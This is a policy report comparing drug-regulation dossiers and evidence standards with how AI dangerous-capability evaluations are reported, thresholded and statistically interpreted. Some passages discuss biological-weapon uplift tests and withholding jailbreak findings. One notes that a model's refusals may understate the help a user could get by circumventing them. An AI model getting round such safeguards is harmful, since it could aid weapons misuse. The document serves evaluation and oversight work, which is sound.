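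Botswana's medicines authority, BoMRA, adapted one of its templates from the generic regulators' version of June 2017. The template shows the company's information in black, the first reviewer's comments in red and the second reviewer's in blue. A reader in another country can therefore see which statements came from the company and what each reviewer concluded. BoMRA's and EMA's templates look different, but they separate evidence from judgement in much the same way.

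The convergence is limited, since all four shared tools concern quality and none covers the clinical trials or the weighing of benefits against risks. Regulators still write their own rules for some clinical work. RAPS's *New FDA MAPP sheds light on clinical pharmacology reviews* describes a recent internal FDA manual on how staff should review clinical pharmacology, meaning how a drug and the body affect each other. It is also unclear how many authorities use the shared templates. The regulators' programme surveyed its members about this in 2020 and planned another survey by the end of 2024.

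### Measuring the effect on reliance

ICH expected the CTD to simplify the exchange of information between authorities, and WHO lists it among the things that make reliance easier. These are plausible judgements about how a common format should help, not measurements of its effect.

The effect would be hard to isolate because authorities rarely adopt the CTD on its own. Suppose an authority relied on 10 foreign reviews a year before it adopted the format and 30 a year afterwards. If it also adopted ICH's test guidelines, joined a regional network and hired five assessors in the same period, the format might account for most of the increase or hardly any of it. Joint projects between regulators have the same problem. In one ICMRA pilot, regulators from different regions assessed changes to approved medicines together (ICMRA (2025)). Regulators in such projects share meetings and personal contacts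 as well as a dossier format, so even a successful pilot couldn't show how much the format contributed.

A small experiment could test whether the CTD layout helps people read a dossier. Researchers could randomly give assessors the same evidence either in CTD order or in the company's own arrangement, then compare how long they took to find ten facts and how many they got wrong. The switch to M4Q(R2) may offer another test if regions adopt it at different times, although that would compare two versions of the CTD rather than the CTD with no common format. Even if the layout helps, whether assessors give more weight to a foreign regulator's conclusions also depends on how far they trust that regulator.

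## Reporting formats for AI evaluations

AI evaluations have no standard reporting format equivalent to the CTD's numbered sections. An official looking for a foreign model's test result may find it in the developer's model report, on a leaderboard (a public ranking of models), in the academic paper that introduced the test, or in an institute's blog post, each with its own layout. The score is usually easy to find, but the details needed to interpret it, such as the limits the tester set or how well human experts did on the same questions, are often missing.

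### What comes with a published score

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is missing from published evaluation results. They counted which details accompanied each score in results from Every Eval Ever, a public repository that stores test results in one data format. By 4 June 2026 their database held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

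These results were grouped into 50,461 entries, each for one model, one benchmark and one scoring rule. In 96.5% of the entries, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For most benchmarks, the check covered only the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, it also covered the testing software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. No entry for an agent test included the plan or the limits.

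The 96.5% figure is a good guide to what a reader finds next to a score, but a weaker guide to what testers wrote down. A careful tester's entry may fail because some models don't let outside users change the temperature, or because a program that copies scores from a leaderboard missed settings explained on another page. An entry that passes may still be impossible to repeat, because the two settings don't include the prompt.

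The database had results from both developers and outside testers for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these combinations, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outside testers' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

Reuel and colleagues also checked each benchmark's documentation for 28 items, such as the benchmark's purpose and known limitations. The median benchmark had about three of them (10.7%). This low score mostly reflects a gap in the audit's own sources. The audit takes many of the items from automatically generated descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had, so a benchmark without one scores badly however well its creators documented it. Among the benchmarks with results for OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%.

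### When two organisations test the same model

Readers usually can't check a model's benchmark score against a result from another organisation. Of 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark in the database, 98.2% had results from only one party. The database includes thousands of models, many of which few organisations had reason to test. Well-known models tend to have results from more organisations, and nineteen had reported results for GPT-5. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, 41% of the 401 models had results from at least two organisations.

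When several organisations reported scores, the scores often disagreed. Reuel and colleagues counted a disagreement when the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, or five percentage points on a test scored from 0 to 100. They found disagreements in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). For example, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

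The 51.9% rate is alarming, but it comes from a small and unusual sample of 181 groups, which make up less than 0.4% of the entries and were not chosen at random. Only 7.2% of the combinations with several reporters showed a disagreement. However, there were about 900 such combinations, so most of them probably had no two scores on the same scoring rule and couldn't show one. The 51.9% is therefore the better estimate of how often scores differ when a comparison is possible.

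Some of the disagreements may also be due to chance, which the five-point threshold does not account for. Suppose two testers each write 100 questions of the same kind, and the model has an 83% chance of answering any of them correctly. Their scores will differ by more than five points about 30% of the time, even if both testers do everything right.

Other disagreements may arise because the scores are for different benchmarks or different models. The program that matched different names for the same benchmark was right in 77.4% of a sample that Reuel and colleagues checked by hand. In one of their examples, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to one organisation and 61.8% according to another. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and if the two organisations tested different sizes, we can't infer anything about their methods from the gap.

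An official who finds two GPT-5 scores 14 points apart would want to know which tester's set-up was closer to local use, but could not find out unless the testers reported their settings.

### A checklist for dangerous capabilities

Most of the benchmarks in the database measure ordinary abilities such as mathematics or coding. A government worried about misuse will be more interested in tests of dangerous abilities, which developers usually describe in their model reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting one kind of these tests, benchmarks on chemistry and biology that could help someone make a weapon. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

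- **Threat:** which misuse the test is relevant to, what results would rule it in or out, and an example question with an answer.
- **Test and marking:** the number and type of questions, and who or what marked the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts and tools.
- **Performance:** the average or best score, its uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
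- **Baseline:** how people did on the test, or another comparison if a human one isn't feasible.
- **Interpretation:** the company's conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A company could meet every criterion with a poor test, although the detail in the report would give readers a better chance of noticing. The first version also leaves out uplift studies and red-teaming.

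Three of STREAM's creators then used it to score reports that companies had published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) covers OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and all three then settled any differences. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

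No report did well throughout. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. But the companies omitted different things. On a virology test, Google DeepMind gave the uncertainty of its score but not how human experts had done, while the other two companies gave the experts' results but not the uncertainty. The best examples of each criterion from all the reports together at least partly met 16 of 23. Each company could therefore improve a lot by copying what its competitors already publish.

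The same virology test, which measures how well a model solves problems in laboratory procedures, shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question and reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, but the easier version may have been unable to show the difference.

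OpenAI stated which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. But readers unfamiliar with the test had no reason to think the choice mattered. Reed and colleagues want companies to explain how such choices may affect the result, as OpenAI did for another test in the same report.

None of the three companies gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of the time, so other companies were probably further behind. Reed and colleagues had helped write the standard they applied, so someone with other priorities might have scored the reports differently.

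### Five formats and their legal status

STREAM is one of several formats that a tester could use, and they do different jobs.

| Format | What it covers | Who fills it in | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | The developer or an outside evaluator | Voluntary |
| Every Eval Ever | Scores and settings, in a form that software can read | Testers, or programs that convert their files | Voluntary, with a working repository |
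| Evaluation Cards | Scores combined with descriptions of the benchmark and model | Mostly software, from existing sources | Voluntary, with a working website |
| CAISI template | Reports on evaluations | Evaluators | Voluntary |
| EU Model Report | A model's systemic risks and the company's measures against them | The developer | A commitment for companies that sign the EU's code of practice |

Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026, resembles the electronic version of the CTD more than its table of contents. Each record has fixed fields for the model, the organisation that tested it, whether that organisation was the developer or an outsider, the software, the data set, the scoring rule and the score. Software can therefore collect results from many sources without anyone copying them out of a PDF. But the usefulness of a record depends on what people enter. In one record for OpenAI's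 GPT-4o, the version of the testing software and the company that ran the model are both listed as "unknown".

Evaluation Cards arranges the same records for human readers. It gives each score a five-level path, from a family of benchmarks down to a subject and a scoring rule, which is its nearest equivalent to the CTD's section numbers. For example, "GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH" becomes an accuracy score on the advanced mathematics part of MATH-500, published by the company Artificial Analysis. The site has a view for researchers that shows which settings differ between two scores, and a summary for officials that might show that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. Reuel and colleagues designed these views after interviewing 12 people who run or use evaluations, most of them in North America, and they acknowledge that they may have missed what readers in poorer countries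 need.

The American template is harder to assess. The Canadian government cites it as an example of a kind of document it expects to become more common, and adds that templates must stay flexible. CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, has no power to impose it; NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a body that helps industry develop voluntary standards and makes voluntary agreements with developers. NIST has also worked on a standard for documenting models and data sets. In September 2025, it was still asking in *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) which parts to make required, recommended or suggested, and how to include test results.

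The EU's Model Report is the only one of the five tied to a law, though indirectly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results. The code of practice gives companies one way to show that they have done so, and those that sign it send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (flaws in the test don't explain the result), external validity and reproducibility. The report is meant for the AI Office, so a government outside the EU sees only what the company or the Commission makes public.

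California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, like the EU's code, require companies to report on risks from the models they use internally, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank IAPS. Anthropic, for example, made Mythos Preview available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. IAPS has written a guide to producing one report that would satisfy all three sets of rules. Drug companies wanted the CTD for much the same reason. However, reports on internal use describe safeguards and remaining risks, and a company could write a good one without presenting its test results in a common layout.

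There is less systematic evidence about 2026 model reports. Reed and colleagues had the impression in 2025 that reports were becoming more detailed, and called for others to repeat their study on newer reports. But more detail doesn't always make a report easier to use. For example, a longer report in Anthropic's own format wouldn't resolve Simula's complaint about in-house methods.

### What evaluators should share and withhold

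The usual objection to fuller reports is that they could do harm. A detailed account of a biology test might teach someone how to make a weapon, or at least draw attention to the idea. A list of the prompts that got past a model's safeguards shows others how to get past them too. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test for later models.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's contribution to the Network's series of essays addresses this problem. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry in 2026, recommends openness by default and lists five things that every evaluator should report:

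- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it applies to
- the method, including how the evaluator marked the answers
- the exact model or system and its settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the results
- any conflict of interest

It also lists three things to consider withholding: data sets with dangerous content, findings about how to attack a model, and test questions that could end up in training data. The Canadian institute thinks evaluators may have to withhold a large proportion of these questions, and says they are still debating how much. For dangerous data sets, it suggests describing how the evaluator created and checked them, perhaps with artificial examples.

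The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has gone into more detail for biology. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sorts the information from a safety test into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general method, models tested, an example task, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as relevant government agencies and other developers | The full account of how an attack might happen, detailed methods, detailed analysis |
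| 3 | Those who need it to prevent harm, such as the developer | Specific weaknesses of a model, private data sets, training data |

Many of the experts the companies consulted wanted elicitation methods to be public, but there wasn't enough agreement, so the brief puts most of the detail in tier 2. It suggests that a public report could still state how many hours the testers spent improving the model's performance. That would help a foreign reader judge whether a low score was due to the model's limited ability or to too little effort by the testers.

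Fixed tiers resolve much of the objection. A common format can have a restricted part, and medicines authorities already receive confidential reports under WHO's procedure. A format also lets the reader tell whether a tester withheld information or never had it. If the space for example questions is marked "withheld because of dangerous content, seen by the UK AI Security Institute", an official knows whom to ask. If a free-form report contains no examples, the official can't tell whether any outsider has looked at the questions.

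Under STREAM, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, a company can leave sensitive details out of its report if it gives them to an independent third party, such as an AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report.

Much of the missing information isn't dangerous. Knowing the temperature setting, the number of questions or the average score of human experts would probably not help a terrorist. Of the three gaps that Reed and colleagues emphasise, example questions and elicitation details can be sensitive, but a company can usually say safely what result would have changed its mind. A single example question with the name of the virus removed would also reveal little and cause little contamination. The objection therefore justifies restricted sections, but it doesn't explain why the public sections contain so little.

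It is stronger when applied to sharing restricted material with many governments. If a confidential drug dossier leaks, a company may lose trade secrets, but the trial results are as valid as before. Leaked test questions may make a test useless for every later model, and nobody can take back a dangerous laboratory procedure once it leaks. The risk increases with each government that receives the material, so a tester has good reason to share it with only a few. The Canadian essay gives the Network's members as examples of institutions that could receive sensitive findings. The Network includes Kenya but not Zambia, and the governments left out often have no testers of their own.

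The tiers can also depend on the result. The Frontier Model Forum says that a company might move the models tested, the example tasks and the main findings out of the public tier if the test revealed a serious weakness. Some of its experts wanted more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, partly because there is then less to hide. Both positions are sensible precautions, but together they mean that foreign governments would receive less detail about dangerous models than about harmless ones. A format could at least require the company to state publicly that it had moved a result to a restricted tier.

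### Rewriting one score as a layered report

Suppose a developer announces that its new model "scored 83% on a virology test". A health ministry abroad can do very little with this result, because it doesn't know whether a virologist would score lower or whether the developer tested the same model that is available in the ministry's country.

The table shows how the developer could report the same result in a format modelled on the CTD, with a section for local information, an interpretation separate from the facts, and fuller records underneath. All details are invented.

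| Part | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Local information | The model on sale in this country is the tested version, with a filter for biology questions added | The public |
| 2. Overview | The developer concludes that the model could help trained laboratory staff solve problems with virus experiments. It scored 83% (3.2), and beat specialists on a harder version (3.3). The test doesn't show whether a beginner would succeed (3.4) | The public |
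| 3. Summary of the test | 3.1: 100 private questions with four options each, one attempt per question, filter off, no internet, temperature and output limit stated. 3.2: 83 correct. 3.3: when asked to mark every correct option, the model scored 58% and specialists 40%. 3.4: limitations. 3.5: one example question with the virus's name removed | The public |
| 4. Full test report | All prompts, how the developer chose them, and results by topic. Of the 17 questions the model failed, it refused to answer 9 | Governments that have agreed to keep it confidential |
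| 5. Questions, answers and transcripts | The complete records, with a public statement from an AI institute that has examined them | The developer and the institute |

The bracketed numbers in the overview work like the CTD's cross-references. An official who doubts that the model beat the specialists can turn to 3.3, which shows that the specialists took the harder version, so the fair comparison is between the model's 58% on that version and their 40%. Comparing the model's 83% on the easier version with the specialists' 40% would have made the model's lead look more than twice as large. Reed and colleagues faced this problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its virology score came from the easier version and the available human scores came from the harder one.

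The number of questions lets the official work out how precise the score is. With a proportion correct *p* on *n* questions, a common formula for the 95% confidence interval is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96. For 83 correct answers out of 100 it gives a range of 74% to 89%, the same range that ISED gives in its own example of a score of 83%. If a competitor's model scores 87% on the test, its range is 79% to 92%. The two overlap so much that the official shouldn't conclude that the competitor's model knows more virology. On 1,000 questions, the range for a score of 83% would be only about 81% to 85%.

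The interval covers uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions like these, but not the chance that it would answer the same questions differently on another day. NIST warns that reports of benchmark results often confuse different meanings of performance, so the summary should state which one its interval refers to.

With the public parts alone, the ministry could check several things:

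- whether the version on sale locally is the one that the developer tested, and how its safeguards differ
- whether the model did better than specialists on the same version of the test
- whether a difference from another model is larger than chance would explain
- whether another institute's test used similar enough settings for a comparison
- whether an independent body has seen the questions

If the ministry also had part 4, it could look into the refusals. Of the 91 questions the model answered, it got 83 (91%) right, so the headline score might understate how much help a user could get by finding a way around the refusals. The ministry could also see whether the wrong answers were concentrated in one topic, and ask the developer for results on the diseases that matter most locally.

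Without part 5, the ministry can't judge for itself whether the questions test practical skill or just textbook knowledge, so it has to rely on the institute's statement. The reliability of that statement depends on the institute's competence and its independence from the developer. The ministry would also have to decide what score is high enough to justify acting, because a reporting format can't settle that.

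A developer that has run the test properly will already have recorded most of this information, so the extra work would mainly be arranging it. That still takes time, and McCaslin and colleagues note that companies often write model reports under intense commercial pressure, so they offer a three-page template. The public parts of the virology report would probably also fit in about three pages.

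## How much evidence is enough, for a medicine and for an AI model

An official may know exactly how a developer ran a virology test without knowing whether a score of 83% is a reason to restrict the model. That decision needs an evidentiary standard, a rule for when results are strong enough to act on. Most test methods and report formats don't include one. ICH's stability guideline is a partial exception, because it explains how to turn test results into a maximum shelf life. Regulators have more elaborate rules for deciding whether a drug works, which is a harder question.

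### How a company shows that a drug works

American law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft issued for comment in June, explains how the agency interprets that phrase. Under the legal definition, the evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations, and qualified experts must be able to conclude from it "fairly and responsibly" that the drug does what its label claims. The definition sets no minimum trial size or statistical threshold. For those, companies look to guidance from FDA and ICH, especially ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), known as E9, and E10, which covers the choice of control group.

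Suppose a company gives its heart failure tablet to 1,000 patients, and 180 of them go to hospital within a year. That number alone doesn't show whether the tablet helped. Some patients would have improved anyway, some feel better because they expect to, and a hopeful doctor may judge borderline cases generously. The company needs a control group. It normally assigns patients at random to the tablet or a placebo, without telling them or their doctors who gets which. FDA also recognises other controls, including an existing treatment, a different dose and records of earlier patients. Earlier patients are the riskiest comparison, because they may have been healthier or had different care. FDA considers this comparison credible mainly when the disease's course without treatment is well known and the drug's effect is too large for bias to explain.

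The company also has to name a primary outcome before the trial starts, and ICH wants it defined precisely. Even "death" is too vague, since the company could compare either how many patients are alive after a year or how long they survive over the whole trial. Without this rule, a company could measure 20 unrelated outcomes and report only the best one. If each has a 2.5% chance of favouring a useless drug, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. ICH says that changing the primary outcome after learning who received the drug is almost always unacceptable.

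The 2.5% is the usual limit on false positives, which statisticians call a one-sided significance level of 0.025. At that level, a drug with no effect would pass 25 trials in every 1,000. The usual limit on false negatives is looser, and ICH gives 10% to 20% as the conventional chance of missing a real effect of the size the company planned for.

Passing the statistical test is not enough for approval. A drug that shortens a cold by 20 minutes might pass easily in a very large trial, so FDA also asks whether the effect matters to patients. It then weighs the benefits against the risks, and may want a larger and more certain benefit from a more dangerous drug.

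### One trial or two

A single trial can succeed by luck, so FDA traditionally expected two. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), Prasad, then a senior FDA official, and Makary, then FDA commissioner, announced that the agency would now normally accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the drug in a related disease or laboratory evidence of how it works.

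Prasad and Makary acknowledge that a second trial reduces a useless drug's chance of passing from 250 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000. But they argue that companies now understand their drugs much better before testing them in patients, so fewer useless drugs reach a trial. The table shows why this matters, assuming that a trial detects 90% of the drugs that work.

| Share of tested drugs that really work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
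|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

One trial may therefore be enough for a drug with strong biological evidence behind it but far too little for a drug that was unlikely to work. Under FDA's draft, the 0.025 level may be too lenient if there was little reason to expect the drug to work, and FDA may accept a less strict level for a deadly disease without good treatments.

Prasad and Makary also point out that two badly designed trials can both mislead. FDA's draft also says that exact copies of a trial can share a flaw, and that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive. The risk of a shared flaw is a better reason to vary the second trial's design than to drop the trial.

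Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced its single-trial policy. In *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter thinks the FDA may in future have to justify asking for a second trial.

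The change means that an FDA approval may rest on less evidence than it did a few years ago. FDA had already approved many drugs on one trial, especially for cancer, so a relying authority has to check the assessment report to see how many trials supported an approval. FDA also wants a single trial to be relevant to medical practice in the United States, with enough American patients. That doesn't help an authority in Zambia, which still has to ask ICH's questions about whether the results apply to a new population.

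### How often FDA and EMA agree

FDA and EMA both use ICH's guidelines, so comparing their decisions gives some idea of how far common standards lead to the same verdicts. Kashoki and colleagues, officials from the two agencies, compared decisions on 107 applications for new medicines from 2014 to 2016. The agencies initially agreed on 91% of approvals, as Paquet reports, and on 98% after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination. According to RAPS's *EMA and FDA historically agree*, only two drugs still had different outcomes. EMA alone approved corifollitropin alfa, a fertility drug, and ataluren, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease.

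Much of this agreement could be due to chance. If each agency approved a random 95% of applications, the two would still agree about 90% of the time. The study also can't separate the effect of common guidelines from that of regular contact. EMA credits years of dialogue, including joint working groups on subjects such as cancer and statistics.

FDA and EMA disagreed most often because they drew different conclusions about whether the drug worked, and next most often because they had different data. Companies often applied to FDA first, so EMA saw additional trials or longer follow-up of the same patients. In those cases EMA was more likely to grant a standard approval or approve a broader use. Two reviews of the same drug may therefore differ only because one is a year older, so a relying authority should check each review's data cutoff date.

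Agencies can also approve the same drug while disagreeing about the evidence. *FDA first to global follow-on* examines cancer drugs that FDA approved through faster routes and that other agencies approved later. In 19 of its 28 approvals, EMA used the same main trials as FDA but differed on at least one part of the analysis. The comparison covers only approvals, so it leaves out the drugs on which the agencies disagreed most.

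Counts of all approved drugs show a wider gap. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, found 347 new drugs that both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023, 185 that only FDA approved, and 42 that only EMA approved. But these counts are a poor measure of disagreement, because many of the drugs with one approval may never have been submitted to the other agency.

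### Aducanumab

Two agencies disagreed about the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after reviewing largely the same trials. Its developer, Biogen, ran two large trials with the same design and stopped both in 2019, when an early analysis suggested that they would fail. In a later analysis with more data, patients on the high dose declined about 22% more slowly than patients on placebo in one trial but did no better in the other.

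Both trials did show that the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. FDA approved aducanumab on that basis in June 2021, against the advice of its outside experts. It used its accelerated route, which lets a company rely on a surrogate outcome, a measurement "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Six months later EMA's committee recommended refusal. In its view, the link between removing amyloid and helping patients was unproven, and it was also concerned about swelling and bleeding in the brain. Biogen withdrew the European application in 2022.

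Common guidelines couldn't settle this dispute. In E9, ICH warns that drugs have often improved a surrogate but turned out to harm patients. It lists what makes a surrogate more credible: a plausible biological link, studies in which the surrogate predicts how patients fare, and trials in which changing the surrogate also changed the outcome. But it doesn't specify how much of this evidence is enough, so FDA and EMA could both follow E9 and still disagree about amyloid.

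A relying authority with both assessment reports could at least see that they differed on whether amyloid predicts memory loss, and could decide which answer it found more convincing.

### Outcomes and thresholds for AI models

Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities resembles running a drug trial that uses a surrogate outcome. A government wants to know whether releasing the model will lead to more attacks or deaths. Testers can't wait for those, so they measure something that may predict them, such as the model's answers to virology questions.

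Such a test is a weak surrogate by ICH's criteria. The link to harm is plausible, since someone making a virus would need to solve laboratory problems. But researchers can't show that models with higher scores have led to more attacks, because such attacks are very rare and a trial would be unethical. A model might also score well but be of little use to a beginner who can't handle a pipette.

Governments and developers also have no common threshold. The leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out the safeguards they will apply once a model reaches a certain level of capability. OpenAI's 2025 framework set one threshold at giving a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known biological threat. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one at the ability to "significantly" help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. The wording is similar, but neither threshold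 is numerical. Each company chose its own tests, decided what result would meet the threshold, and could revise its framework later.

The EU's code of practice also requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility (Appendix 3). But these requirements don't establish what score is too high. The code leaves companies to decide that by defining and justifying their own tiers of risk.

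| Question | New drug at FDA | Developers' frameworks | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the evidence show? | A benefit that matters to patients, on an outcome named in advance | Whether the model has reached a described capability | Whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable |
| What result is enough? | Usually a one-sided level of 0.025 and a meaningful effect | The company's judgement | The company's own risk tiers |
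| How good must the tests be? | Adequate and well controlled, under detailed rules | The company decides | Valid inside and outside the test, and reproducible |
| Who judges first? | FDA | The company | The company, which reports to the AI Office |

The approach in the right-hand column is closer to drug regulation than the developers' frameworks are, mainly because a public body reads the result. But two companies could sign the code, get the same score on the same test, and still place their models in different tiers.

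### Which mistake to guard against

Before choosing a threshold, a regulator has to decide what to assume when the evidence is unclear. FDA assumes that a drug doesn't work until the company shows that it does. The 2.5% limit protects patients from useless drugs, and a company with an inconclusive trial doesn't get approval. There is no agreed equivalent of this assumption for AI.

Suppose a government considers a model dangerous if it completes a certain attack in more than 20% of attempts. A model succeeds in 6 of 50 attempts, or 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 24%. Because the interval includes 20%, the test doesn't establish whether the model is above or below the threshold. An official who presumes models safe would therefore treat this one as safe, and an official who presumes them dangerous would treat it as dangerous.

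Developers have sometimes been cautious when the evidence was inconclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, but it applied stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. Another developer with the same evidence could have chosen differently.

A company can also move the threshold after seeing the score. To guard against this in drug trials, the company writes down in advance the outcome it will measure and the analysis it will run, and under E9 only the planned analyses count as confirmatory. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly recommends that AI evaluators document and approve their experiments, and even draft the report of the results, before they start work on the model. A developer could easily publish a sentence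 such as "we will treat the model as dangerous if it scores above 60%" before testing, which would supply one of the details that Reed and colleagues found missing from all three model reports they scored.

### When 87 is not better than 83

A model's score measures how it did on the questions in a test, but people usually want to know how it would do on others. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, therefore distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the test could have included.

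Suppose a model always answers the same 83 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 17. It will score 83% every time the test is repeated, so its benchmark accuracy is certain, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain because another 100 questions might include 10 that it can't answer, or 25. Only more questions can reduce that uncertainty. If a model instead has an 83% chance of answering each question correctly, running the test ten times is about as useful as adding questions, and narrows the margin of error from about 7 percentage points to just over 2.

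Real tests fall between these extremes. NIST describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of tasks, word problems about simple tables and questions about whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models were more consistent when they repeated the same table question, but their results varied more from one table question to the next. Tests with the same average can therefore need different remedies, depending on where the variation comes from.

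Keller and colleagues use a statistical model that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. They applied it to 22 leading models on three benchmarks, and it usually gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did. The method relies on more assumptions, though some can be checked against the data. They also found that on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science, the difficulty that question writers had assigned was only weakly related to the difficulty estimated from the models' answers. A threshold such as "solves expert-level problems" may therefore mean little if the problems experts consider hard are not the ones AI models tend to get wrong.

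In the earlier virology example, the competitor's 87 out of 100 beats the first model's 83 on benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, the first model's interval of 74% to 89% includes the competitor's score, but such an overlap is only a rough guide. A better method is to calculate an interval for the difference itself. If the models answered separate sets of questions, it is

$$(p_2 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

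where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores and *n* is the number of questions each model answered. The result runs from about −6 to +14 percentage points. The competitor could be somewhat worse at virology or a good deal better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of four points, the tester would need about 1,250 questions for each model.

Giving both models the same questions ensures that neither gets an easier set, but a four-question gap would still be too small to show that one model is better. The gap is most convincing if the competitor correctly answered every question the first model did, plus four more. Even then, if the models were equally good, the chance that all four differences would favour the same model is 1 in 8, well above the usual 5% threshold.

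Concluding that the models are equally good would be just as wrong. ICH warns that when a trial compares a new drug with an existing one, failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. A company that wants to claim equivalence must state in advance the largest difference it would consider acceptable, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit in both directions. If the ministry considered differences of up to five points unimportant, an interval of −6 to +14 would show neither that the competitor is better nor that the two models are equivalent.

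### Showing that a model can't do something

Many safety decisions depend on a claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability. Suppose testers let a model attempt an attack 50 times and it fails every time. It is tempting to report a success rate of zero, but a model that succeeds occasionally could also fail 50 times in a row. The highest success rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures satisfies

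$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

If a model fails all 50 attempts, the test can't exclude a success rate of nearly 6%, because a model that succeeds 5.8% of the time would have a 5% chance of failing every attempt. To exclude a rate of 1% by the same standard, the testers need 299 failures and no successes.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
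| 299 | 1.0% |

The British institute gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at its simulated company network. A weaker model that failed all ten might still have a true success rate of about one in four. Running 300 attempts at the institute's limit of 100 million tokens each could take up to 30 billion tokens, so cost quickly becomes a problem for long tasks.

Whether a 1% success rate matters depends on how often an attacker can try. A model that succeeds 1% of the time is of little use to someone who will be caught if the first attempt fails, but someone who can run it 300 times unnoticed has about a 95% chance of at least one success. The threshold should therefore account for how easily an attacker could repeat the attempt and recognise when it had worked.

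The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the test gives the model a fair chance to succeed. If the testers used a prompt that made the model refuse, or didn't give it a tool that any attacker would have, it could fail 10,000 times and the formula would still exclude a success rate of 0.03% or higher. The formula describes only what would happen if the testers repeated the same set-up, including its mistakes. The same is true of the interval around 83%. If elicitation was weak, the true figure could be much higher, and if the questions test memory for textbooks, even a precise score is poor evidence of laboratory skill.

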